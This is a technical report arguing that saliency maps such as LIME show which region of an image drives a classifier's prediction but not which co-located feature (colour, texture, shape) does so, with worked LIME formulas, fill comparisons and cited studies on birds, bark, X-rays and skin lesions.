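# Why saliency maps such as LIME cannot say which feature in a highlighted region drives an image classifier

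## What a saliency map tells you and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species, or "pneumonia" and "healthy". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For each class, the network computes a class score, a number that is higher the better the picture fits the class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

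An image classifier gives a prediction without reasons. Someone who has to act on that prediction, such as a doctor with one X-ray or a biologist with one photograph, will want to know what in the picture led to it. People usually use a saliency map, or heatmap, which uses colour or brightness to show how much each pixel or region influenced the classifier's output. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines it as a plot of which part of the picture is important for the decision. Such a plot shows where the important part is but leaves open which feature there influenced the classifier.

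### One wing, three features

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the species of a bird in a photograph, and the bird's wing is red, striped and pointed. A region is a set of pixels that a saliency method scores as one unit, and the wing could be one. A feature is a visual property a classifier can respond to, such as colour, texture, shape or size. Much of the technical literature also calls a pixel or patch a feature, which blurs the difference between features and regions. The wing has at least three features, which are co-located because the same pixels carry all of them.

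Suppose the saliency map for this prediction highlights the wing. If the map is accurate, a viewer can conclude that the wing mattered more than the branch behind it, but not whether the classifier used the wing's red color, its stripes, its pointed outline, or some combination. One classifier might have learned that this species is red, another that it has stripes, and another that its wings taper, and we would expect a highlighted wing from any of them. Saliency maps are ambiguous in this way because one explanation fits several classifiers that rely on different features. Given a young bird of the same species with a brown striped wing, the classifier that relies on red will fail, but the others may not.

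A counterfactual image is an altered version of the input that looks as similar to the original as possible but that the classifier assigns to a different class (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, *GANterfactual*, 2020). For the bird, it might be the same photograph with the wing recoloured brown and its stripes and outline unchanged. If that alteration alone changes the predicted species, colour mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a counterfactual system called StylEx, gives a hypothetical example with cats and dogs in which enlarging the pupils lowers the probability of "cat" by ten per cent. The example identifies a property, pupil size, and the direction of its effect, neither of which a heatmap highlighting the eyes would show.

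### What the common maps produce

Four kinds of map come up again and again, and they differ a good deal in how they arrive at their scores.

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces one weight for each superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, by switching patches on and off and fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs.
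- A gradient map, the method of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gives each pixel a value for how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in that pixel.
- Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), produces a coarse heatmap of the areas that support a chosen class, using signals from a late layer of the network.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the output backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it.

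Saliency methods differ, but they all assign a number to each place in the image. Simonyan and colleagues aimed to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the class score. A colour pixel has three channels and therefore three gradients, so they kept only the largest to give each pixel one value. Recent methods keep this form. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the network to recognise a given class.

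To find out what drives a cat score, *Deep Learning for Physicists* suggests removing the whiskers, changing the cat's colours or adding something to the background. Making these feature changes one at a time would reveal a lot about the classifier. But the plot that follows records only how sensitive the score is at each pixel, so the information about individual features is lost.

### Unfaithful maps and ambiguous maps

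Readers often confuse two criticisms of saliency maps. The first is that a map can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the classifier computes. An unfaithful map marks a place that did not drive the decision, or misses one that did.

In a localisation test on chest X-rays, radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and researchers compared these outlines with the areas highlighted by seven saliency methods. Overall, all seven matched the outlines less well than a separate group of radiologists did, and the best method did worst on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because the classifier may itself have relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. A faithful map would then highlight that part instead of the abnormality.

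The other complaint is that saliency maps are ambiguous. Even when a map is perfectly faithful and marks the right region, the viewer cannot tell what about that region mattered. Better localisation or a higher score on a faithfulness test would not fix this.

*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) presents a network that uses texture and colour to identify tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. Its developers ran Grad-CAM on 200 test images and found that the maps highlighted bark, not background. They then checked the maps' faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes the highest-scored pixels first and tracks how fast the classifier's confidence drops, so a lower figure is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.298, against 0.342 for a random control. The insertion test adds the pixels back, so a higher figure is better, and Grad-CAM scored 0.476 against 0.354. When the developers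 randomised the last parts of the network, the maps became nearly uniform, which is evidence that they had depended on what the network learned.

So the maps are reasonably faithful, though by a modest margin. *BarkNet-Lite* attributes the small margin to texture, since a texture classifier uses evidence from all over the trunk. That may well be right, but a classifier that relied on colour would also use the whole trunk, and none of these tests distinguishes between the two.

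### Who raised the complaint

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, acknowledged that if a model labels sepia-toned images "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label. Sepia is a colour property of the whole picture, which LIME's superpixel representation cannot express. They presented this as a drawback of one choice of representation and did not pursue it further.

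Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the point a general objection in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that a saliency map can help to show which parts of an image are irrelevant but leaves out how the network uses the relevant parts. The preprint illustrated this with a picture that a network had labelled as a cat. The revised text, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which became a journal article in 2019, instead used a photograph for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. The maps therefore did not explain why the network would favour one class over the other.

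The husky example raises two separate problems. Rudin suggests that maps for different classes often coincide because maps tend to highlight edges. If that happened here, the maps may also have been unfaithful, since the edges in a photograph are there whatever the network does. But the argument around the example assumes that the explanation is accurate, and it holds under that assumption. The husky score and the flute score are calculated differently from the same pixels. Both can depend heavily on the same area while responding to different features in it, in which case two faithful maps will agree.

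Rudin objects to publishing maps only for the correct class, because readers then don't learn that the map for a wrong class looks just as convincing. Drawing that second map takes little extra work. It helps most when two objects are in different parts of the picture, and least when the rival classes depend on the same pixels.

Rudin drew the much broader conclusion that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read directly instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. That advice is still disputed. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored slightly higher than a readable one (0.917 against 0.900 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect), and explanations of the opaque model recovered most of what the readable one would have shown. Readers can accept the narrower point about saliency maps whichever side they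 take.

Mertes and colleagues made this point about medical images. Once people know which areas were important, they wrote, they inevitably ask why. Pneumonia shows up on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a clouding of the lung, which they class as texture. A map can highlight the clouded part of the lung, but it does not show that the clouding is what drove the classification. They also tested this with lay participants, comparing LIME and LRP maps with counterfactual images. The journal version, *GANterfactual* (2022), adds that a counterfactual shows what the input could have looked like, whereas a map shows only where a change would make a difference.

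*Explaining in Style* lists two limitations of heatmaps. They cannot display properties such as size and colour, and they can show which areas to change but not how to change them. The paper describes size and colour as "not spatially localized", which is a little loose. In its example, a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs, the relevant property is eye size, and an eye has a definite location. A heatmap can highlight the eye, but it cannot show that the eye's size, rather than its colour, is relevant.

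*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same Augsburg researchers, states that attribution methods tell users which features are important, while counterfactuals also convey how those features would have to change. The claim about attribution methods holds for the data in the paper's own experiment. The inputs were short descriptions of historical documents, with entries for parchment colour, word count and year, so a score attached to "parchment colour" names a property. A photograph has no such entries, and its scores attach to pixels or patches, so they don't identify which property of a highlighted region is important.

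By 2022 other groups were describing the gap as one between "where" and "what". In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examined a map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlighted the bird's head, particularly its black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour of those parts, their shape, or both had influenced the classification. They attribute this to a single map superimposing the results of many separate processes inside the network. They also found that maps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so the location reveals little about what distinguishes one species from another.

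Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, compared heatmaps with what human experts do. A birdwatcher they interviewed circled parts of a photograph to identify a Bell's vireo, much as a heatmap would highlight them. But the birdwatcher also described what was in each circle: a bill slightly thicker than a warbler's, weak wing bars and a longish tail. Those descriptions identified the bird, and a heatmap doesn't provide them.

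### When a good and a bad reason share the same pixels

Saliency maps are good at revealing when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. Rudin mentions a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" inside X-ray images instead of the medical content, and concedes that even a black box with an explanation would have exposed the mistake. The word and the lungs are in different places, so a map can highlight one without the other. Research on spurious features, which happen to accompany a class but are not a sound basis for recognising it, often assumes this separation. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines a spurious attribute as something that tends to occur with an object but is not part of it, such as food or flowers near the object.

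A feature can be part of the object and still be a bad basis for classifying it. If every bark photograph of one species came from a single damp, shaded site, the bark would look darker because it was wet. The fissures would be a legitimate basis for the classification and the darkness a spurious one, but the same pixels would carry both. A network that had learned the darkness would pass a check that its maps fall on the trunk, then fail on pictures taken on a dry day. *BarkNet-Lite* raises the general worry that an accurate classifier trained on pictures clustered by site "may be right for a reason that will not survive deployment". Maps that fall on bark rule out the background as the reason, but not the darkness of the bark. The same difficulty arises, with higher stakes, in images of skin lesions, where colour, border and texture share one small patch of skin.

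Researchers who have only a saliency map tend to infer which feature matters. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports on a network that recognises Hercules on worn and varied coins. Its maps concentrated on a spot around the figures' legs, so the paper infers that his legs must look somewhat distinctive. That is a sensible guess, and a focused map gives people a small area to search for patterns, but the legs could be distinctive in their outline, their pose or the modelling of the muscles. On a badly worn coin, the outline may survive after the modelling has gone, and researchers can't tell from the map whether the network would still recognise him.

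## How LIME scores regions and why different classifiers get the same map

LIME is worth examining because we can find the exact step at which it loses the information about individual features, and because it is widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025. LIME treats the classifier as a black box, ignoring the network's internals and using only its outputs for altered versions of a photograph. The formulas and default settings below come from *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), which works out mathematically what the scores measure.

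### From a photograph to a map

LIME first divides the photograph into d regions. Its default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together. A region therefore tends to have a fairly even colour. The photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used to test large networks had about 60 regions on average.

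LIME then prepares a fill for each region, to paint over it when switching it off. The default fill is the region's mean colour, but users can instead choose one colour for all regions, such as black.

Next, LIME makes the altered photographs, 1,000 of them by default. For each one it tosses a fair coin for every region and records the results in a vector z, a list of d ones and zeros. If z_j = 1, region j stays as it was. If z_j = 0, the fill replaces it. A pixel u in region j therefore takes the value

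x_u = z_j ξ_u + (1 − z_j) ξ̄_u

where ξ_u is the pixel's original value and ξ̄_u is its value in the fill. The result is a composite, a picture in which some regions are original and the rest are fill.

LIME runs the classifier f on every composite and records the output y = f(x), usually the probability of the class f predicted for the original photograph. XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* uses a photograph of a parrot whose top class has a probability of 0.833. Switching off the regions that cover the parrot's head lowers the probability to 0.648, while switching off less important regions hardly changes it.

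Composites that keep more of the original count for more. If s of the d regions are off, the composite's weight is

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), with D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

Here D is the cosine distance between z and a vector of all ones, which represents the untouched photograph. The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. A composite with half its regions off has a weight of about 0.50, and one with three-quarters off has about 0.14.

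In practice the weights vary less than this suggests, because fair coins switch off about half the regions nearly every time. With 60 regions, most weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a set of 1,000 composites probably won't include one that keeps three-quarters of the regions. LIME's explanations are called "local", but they come from pictures that are about half fill, so the choice of fill matters a great deal.

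Finally, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − β_1 z_i1 − … − β_d z_id)² + λ‖β‖²

where i runs over the composites. This is weighted ridge regression. The last term, with λ = 1 by default, pulls the coefficients towards zero, but with 1,000 composites and 100 or fewer regions it has little effect, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis. The coefficient β_j is region j's score. The map usually highlights the five regions with the largest positive scores.

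The 2016 version differed in that Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the regions, measured distance differently and selected a limited number of regions (ten in their example photographs) before fitting the final weights. None of these differences affects the argument below.

### What a score measures

Since the coin tosses are random, the scores change somewhat from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they settle down as the number of composites grows, and that the limit is

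β_j = (1/c) { σ₁ E[π f(x)] + σ₂ E[π z_j f(x)] + σ₃ Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f(x)] }

E is the average over all possible coin tosses, and c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are constants that depend only on the number of regions and the bandwidth. The theorem is a weak guarantee for everyday use because the number of composites it requires grows with the seventh power of d and includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), which is e^64 at the default bandwidth. But in experiments on simple functions of handwritten digits, LIME's scores with its usual 1,000 composites were close to the predicted ones.

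The formula becomes much easier to read when the bandwidth is very large. All composites then count equally, and the limit is

β_j = 2(E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f])

The first term in the bracket is the classifier's average output over composites that keep region j, and the second is its average over all composites. Because exactly half the composites keep the region, the overall average lies midway between the average with the region kept and the average with it replaced by fill. The score therefore equals E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f | z_j = 0], the difference between those two averages. The default bandwidth makes the weights uneven, but with dozens of regions they are close enough to equal for this difference to be a good approximation of the score.

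Garreau and Mardaoui checked that such scores make sense for a very simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With black fill, if a detected shape lies inside one region, LIME correctly gives that region a score of 1 and all the others 0. If the shape extends over p regions, the large-bandwidth formula gives each of them an equal score of 1/2^(p−1), which is one half for two regions. (The paper's text gives 1/2^p, but that does not fit its own formula or the score of 1 for a single region.) LIME can therefore correctly identify where the evidence is.

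The region scores already omit some information about how the classifier combines regions. For example, one classifier might output 1 only if two regions are both present, a second might output 1 if either is present, and a third might add 0.5 for each one present. The large-bandwidth formula gives both regions a score of 0.5 in all three cases. The fits differ in the constant β_0, which the map does not show.

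In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) found a similar mismatch in a photograph that a network had classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. The two highest-scoring regions had coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. When they kept only the first region and filled the other ten with their mean colours, the probability was 77%, and restoring the second region added just four percentage points. They replaced the linear model with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the composites by which regions are on. The tree can represent combinations of regions that a linear model cannot, but it cannot recover anything about the features within a region because it works from the same composites.

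### Agreement on the composites

With d regions, each either on or off, there are 2^d possible composites. The photograph, the regions and the fill determine these composites, and LIME runs the classifier only on them. The coin tosses and the weights do not depend on the classifier.

Suppose two classifiers give the same output on every composite, though they may disagree on every other image. With the same coin tosses, LIME would fit the same linear model to the same numbers and draw the same map for both. With different tosses, the maps would differ only by chance. Using a million composites instead of a thousand would reduce this variation and bring both maps closer to the same limit.

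Two classifiers can agree on every composite made from a photograph and still rely on different features. Sixty regions make more than a billion billion composites, but all of them come from the same photograph, and each region appears in only two states, original or filled in. For the bird with the red, striped, pointed wing, every composite shows either that wing or a patch of fill in its place. None shows a brown striped wing or a plain red one, the pictures on which a colour classifier and a stripe classifier would disagree.

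Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that LIME's explanations are linear, meaning that the limiting scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. The difference between two classifiers' scores is therefore the score of the function obtained by subtracting one classifier from the other. If the classifiers agree on every composite, that function is zero on all of them, so both classifiers get the same limiting scores, however much they disagree on other images. If they differ by at most 0.01 on every composite, the large-bandwidth formula implies that each region's scores differ by at most 0.02.

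LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, so the same reasoning applies to two classes within one network, such as the husky and the flute in Rudin's example. If the two class scores rise and fall together across the composites, the two maps will be the same.

### Five classifiers with one score

Switching off a region removes several co-located features in one go, and a small example shows what follows from this. Consider a photograph in which only one region matters. Let c be 1 if the region has its original colour and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if it has its original texture and 0 if not. Here are five classifiers that use these two features differently:

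- A = 0.1 + 0.8c relies on colour alone.
- B = 0.1 + 0.8t relies on texture alone.
- C = 0.1 + 0.8ct needs both together.
- D = 0.1 + 0.8 max(c, t) needs at least one of them, and either will do.
- E = 0.1 + 0.4c + 0.4t gives each of them half the credit.

In the original photograph, c and t are both 1, and every classifier outputs 0.9. If black fill removes colour and texture completely, c and t both become 0 and every classifier outputs 0.1. The large-bandwidth formula then gives 2(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 for all five. The default bandwidth gives the same answer, apart from slight shrinkage due to λ, because each output depends only on whether this region is on, and a straight line fits two values exactly.

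| Classifier | Colour and texture | Colour only | Texture only | Neither | Score with black fill | Score with mean-colour fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The five classifiers differ only in the two middle columns of outputs, "colour only" and "texture only", and filling the region with black never produces either kind of picture. LIME's score of 0.8 is faithful for all five, since replacing the region with black lowers each classifier's output by 0.8, but it can't be used to tell the classifiers apart.

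### The fill decides which feature LIME tests

Mean-colour fill, LIME's default, removes the region's texture but keeps its average colour, so t drops to 0 while c stays at 1. The score is now the first column of outputs minus the second, which is 0 for A and D, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.4 for E.

Classifier A relies only on this region's colour, yet the region scores 0, as an irrelevant patch of background would, and does not appear on A's map. The region also scores 0 for D, because the remaining colour is enough to keep D's output high. A viewer who does not know about the fill could easily conclude from either result that the classifier ignores the region.

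Running LIME once with each fill would help a little. A score of 0.8 with black and 0 with the mean colour would narrow the five candidates to A and D. Separating A from D would require changing the colour while keeping the original texture, which counterfactual images can do.

A calculation with actual pixel values gives the same result. Suppose that a classifier's output is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, with a weight w_u for pixel u. For such a linear classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that region j's score at any bandwidth is

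β_j = Σ_{u in region j} w_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u)

LIME multiplies each pixel's difference from the fill by the pixel's weight and adds up the results. For example, a region might have four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whose mean is 0.5. One classifier has the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), so it responds to the region's total brightness. Another has the weights (−2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5), so it responds to the contrast between the first two pixels and the last two.

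With black fill, every ξ̄_u is 0. The brightness classifier scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0, and the contrast classifier scores −0.5 − 1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 2.0. With mean fill, the pixels differ from the fill by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The brightness classifier then scores 0, while the contrast classifier still scores 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2.0. Any linear classifier that weights all the pixels of a region equally gets a score of 0 there with mean fill, however large the weights are.

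Filling regions with black also has a limitation, because LIME cannot measure the effect of a region that is already black. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, a linear classifier had large weights over a black part of a handwritten-digit image. Switching that region off changed nothing, so the region scored 0.

Real networks are not linear, so this formula may not apply to them accurately. Garreau and Mardaoui tested it on several networks. They approximated each network by a linear function, averaging the network's gradients along the path from the photograph to the fill, and compared the five top regions the formula predicted with the five LIME chose. They measured the overlap as the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct regions in the two lists. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3, where a random choice would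 give about 0.05. The linear formula is therefore only a rough guide to the map for large networks, but the agreement argument does not depend on it and holds for any classifier.

### What the usual fills leave behind

Tests on real photographs confirm that mean-colour fill leaves a lot for a classifier to use. In the Eskimo dog photograph, filling all the regions but one with their mean colours lowered the probability only from 83% to 77%. Filling the same ten regions with black lowered it to 9% and made Siberian husky the most likely class. *LIMEtree* then compared the LIME scores for the two fills, using the same coin tosses so that only the fill varied. The top two regions scored 0.409 and 0.326 with mean fill, but 0.299 and 0.332 with black fill, so they swapped first and second place.

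Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tested this more broadly on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They compared eight fills: six fixed colours, a random colour for each region, and the mean colour. As they switched off more regions, they measured how much the probability of the original top class changed from its starting value. The fixed and random colours had similar effects. Mean fill changed the probability less than any of them, and the gap widened as they increased the number of regions from 5 to 40. A small region usually has an even colour, so filling it with its mean colour changes it little.

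They conclude that people should avoid mean fill. That is sound advice for measuring how much a region matters with all its features taken together. But mean fill does test something narrower, whether the classifier uses anything in the region beyond its average colour. Because mean fill is LIME's default setting, users who accept the default run this narrower test without knowing it.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They report that it predicted "wolf" if there was snow "or light background at the bottom". These are different features, but a map that highlights the bottom of the picture is consistent with both. *LIMEtree* points out that snow filled with its mean colour becomes an off-white mosaic that still resembles snow. If a classifier relied on the brightness of the ground, mean fill would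 leave that brightness in place and so hide the feature that drove the prediction. Grey fill, which the 2016 paper describes, would remove the brightness together with the texture of the snow.

Filling a region with a fixed colour also causes problems. Using black as a neutral fill assumes that the classifier does not associate black with any class. A solid patch also leaves an object's outline visible where the region's border follows the object's edge. If the bird's pointed wing is painted black, its shape can still be seen. A classifier that relies on that shape could still recognise the bird, and the wing would then get a low score even though its shape mattered.

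In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured how often a network still recognised an object after it was replaced with different fills. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, which the network classified with 92.3% accuracy, and replaced the whole bird in each. The network still named the right species in 26.4% of the photographs when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they painted it grey, 8.9% when a generative model painted in background, and 4.4% when they used random noise. Some of these correct answers must come from the surroundings, but those stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain why accuracy was so much higher with blurring. A blurred bird still has its colours and rough shape, so blurring mostly tests fine detail.

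No fixed fill seems to work everywhere. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight of them on a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid", including black, the region's mean colour and various averages from the rest of the picture. LIME did not rank the plaster as the top region with any of them, although the network's gradients suggested that it mattered. They say that LIME struggles when the fill resembles the region or when the region's shape reveals what was there. Since black was among the eight fills, a similar colour is unlikely to explain every failure, and the visible outline of the plaster may well have contributed.

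### More realistic fills

Patches of solid colour also make the composites unlike the images the classifier was trained on. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 grey-filled composites for each. For about a fifth of these 100,000 composites, the network's top answer was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When a network reacts to the pattern of grey patches, its output gives little information about the regions they cover.

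Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed a generated fill to deal with this. A generative model looks at the part of the picture that remains and paints plausible content into the gap, much as photo-editing software does when it removes a passer-by. In theory, the classifier's output without a region r is then an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

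p(class | rest of image) = E[p(class | rest of image, generated content in r)]

The method estimates this average by sampling images from the generative model. Chang and colleagues call these images counterfactual, but the images only need to look plausible. As this report uses the term, a counterfactual image must also change the predicted class.

The main version of FIDO, Chang and colleagues' own method, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the class score when a generative model paints the rest. It does not use LIME's regions or linear model. They tested the location of the highlighted pixels in two ways. First, they cropped the photograph to the smallest box around those pixels and checked whether the network still recognised the class, giving credit for small boxes. On this measure, where lower is better, FIDO scored −0.021 with its best generative model and between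 0.728 and 0.836 with mean, blurred or random fill. The second test was whether the map could be used to draw a box around the whole object, and FIDO did slightly worse at this with that generative model than with the simple fills. Chang and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the second test, since a map that marks only the few pixels a network needs will not cover the whole object.

Agarwal and Nguyen used a generated fill in LIME and left the rest of the method unchanged. The network's predictions for the composites no longer clustered in a few odd classes, and the maps varied less from run to run. In a deletion test on ImageNet photographs, the score improved from 0.1355 to 0.1171. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the new maps consistently highlighted an eye, while the ordinary LIME maps seemed to change at random. The new maps are more faithful, but they are as ambiguous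 as before about which feature in a highlighted region drives the classifier.

A newer generative model makes far more convincing pictures. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 composites with 10,000 real photographs, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 6.7 with the newer model's fill, 30.5 with LIME's mean colours, and 56.5 with the older generative model that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. With the newer model's fill, LIME did pick out the plaster in the "band-aid" photograph.

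A generative model that fills gaps realistically may paint back what LIME is meant to remove. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues switched off a region with three rose hips, and the model restored them almost perfectly from traces left at the border. They had to enlarge the gap by eight pixels on every side before the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence fell. The content of one gap can also depend on which other regions are off, and they suspect this is one reason their scores were slightly less stable than those of ordinary LIME. For their 100 test photographs, agreement between the rankings from repeated runs was 0.852 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME.

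Even a perfect generated fill would not distinguish classifiers A to E, because it still replaces the whole region. If the generative model always paints plain background where the wing was, colour and texture both disappear, and all five classifiers score 0.8, as they did with black. If it instead paints a red striped wing back in 30% of the composites and background in the rest, all five scores drop to 0.56. To tell the classifiers apart, the model would sometimes have to paint a wing with only one of the two features. But if red and stripes nearly always occur together in its training photographs, a realistic model will rarely do this.

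## Why smaller regions and pixel-level maps do not remove the ambiguity

Dividing a highlighted region into smaller pieces, or scoring every pixel separately, separates features that lie in different places. If a network relies on either a bird's eye or its beak, regions small enough to contain one without the other will show which. Red and stripes on the same wing are harder to separate because they occupy the same place, however finely the wing is divided.

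### Dividing the wing

Suppose LIME splits the wing into four equal patches and blacks out patches to test their effect. One classifier outputs 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of the wing that is still red. Another uses the same formula with the share that is still striped. Blacking out a patch removes a quarter of the red and a quarter of the stripes, so every patch scores 0.2 for both classifiers. With 40 equal patches, every patch scores 0.02 for both.

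Making the patches narrower than a stripe does not help either. A patch that small has a colour but contains no stripes, because a striped pattern spans many patches. Painting one black removes a little red and also damages the pattern, so the classifier's output may change whether it relies on red or on stripes.

Better regions can still make a map more informative. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into 16 types, such as invoices and budgets. Many of these documents carry identification codes that give away their type, and networks learn to use the codes as a shortcut. When the researchers used text-recognition software to draw a region around each piece of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, tends to merge a code with the paper around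 it. With SLIC's regions, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents and averaged about 39th in the other ten.

Even so, a highlighted code does not show whether the network responded to particular digits, to the typeface or to the code's position on the page. To find out, someone would have to change the digits while keeping the typeface and position the same.

Very small regions also make the scores less reliable, because LIME has to estimate more scores from the same number of composites. Telnoff and colleagues measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.933 with the text regions alone, but 0.615 when they also divided the rest of the page with a grid of 30 by 10 cells.

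### Regions that follow objects

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LIME on a network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network counts the pixels of certain colours in an image of coloured patches and outputs the most common colour. All the pixels in the patches, and none in the background, are therefore relevant.

Zhang and colleagues ran LIME with three ways of drawing regions: Quickshift, LIME's default; Felzenszwalb, another conventional algorithm; and Segment Anything (SAM), a large neural network that outlines objects. They scored each map with F1, which is high only if the map covers most of the relevant pixels and little else. LIME scored below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb, at least 0.5 but below 0.6 with Quickshift, and at least 0.6 with SAM. They explain that a region that includes some background spreads its score over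 irrelevant pixels.

Even a map with a perfect F1 would show only that the patches matter, not that this network uses colour and ignores the patches' shapes. The researchers know that because they built the network.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME built around SAM. DSEG-LIME discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels and assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment. It arranges overlapping segments in a tree, with whole objects above their parts. LIME then scores the large segments. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important ones into parts, such as a car's doors and windscreen, and runs LIME again.

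A test on 100 ImageNet photographs compared DSEG-LIME with four conventional ways of drawing regions. Removing the highlighted regions changed the network's prediction for 72 photographs with DSEG-LIME and for 33 to 44 with the others. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the prediction for 77 photographs with DSEG-LIME and for 79 with the best conventional method. DSEG-LIME also highlighted slightly larger areas, which may explain part of its advantage in the removal test.

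In a study with 87 participants, DSEG-LIME's maps received an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, while those of the other methods received between 1.99 and 3.25. The participants rated how much intuitive sense the maps made, which favours regions that look like objects. The paper acknowledges that an intuitive explanation may not match how the network works.

Regions that follow objects can make the ambiguity worse. In one of the paper's examples, a single region covers an entire airliner, so its outline, paint and windows all share one score. Splitting the airliner into parts would separate the wings from the tail, but each part would still have both a colour and a shape.

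### Editing a region instead of hiding it

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) recognised in *LIMEcraft* that LIME needed more than better regions. Their tool lets users draw their own regions or upload an outline, such as one a doctor has drawn around a lesion. Users can also change a region's colour, shape, position or rotation and see a table of the class probabilities before and after the edit.

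These edits produce images of a kind missing from LIME's composites. Recolouring a lesion while leaving its texture and outline alone gives the "texture only" case from the table of five classifiers. The useful evidence is how much the edit changes the classifier's probability. LIMEcraft can also draw a LIME map of the edited image, but that map has the same limits as any other LIME map.

Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes. It gave one photograph a 54.79% probability of being a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, the network classified it as a benign keratosis-like lesion with 99.80% probability. When they enlarged the lesion instead, the probability of nevus fell by only 8.5%, but melanoma became the most likely class at 52.86%. Digitally removing the hairs lowered the nevus probability to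 33.54%, and melanoma was again the most likely class. The paper says removing the hairs did not have a drastic effect, though a change from mole to melanoma would matter a great deal to a patient.

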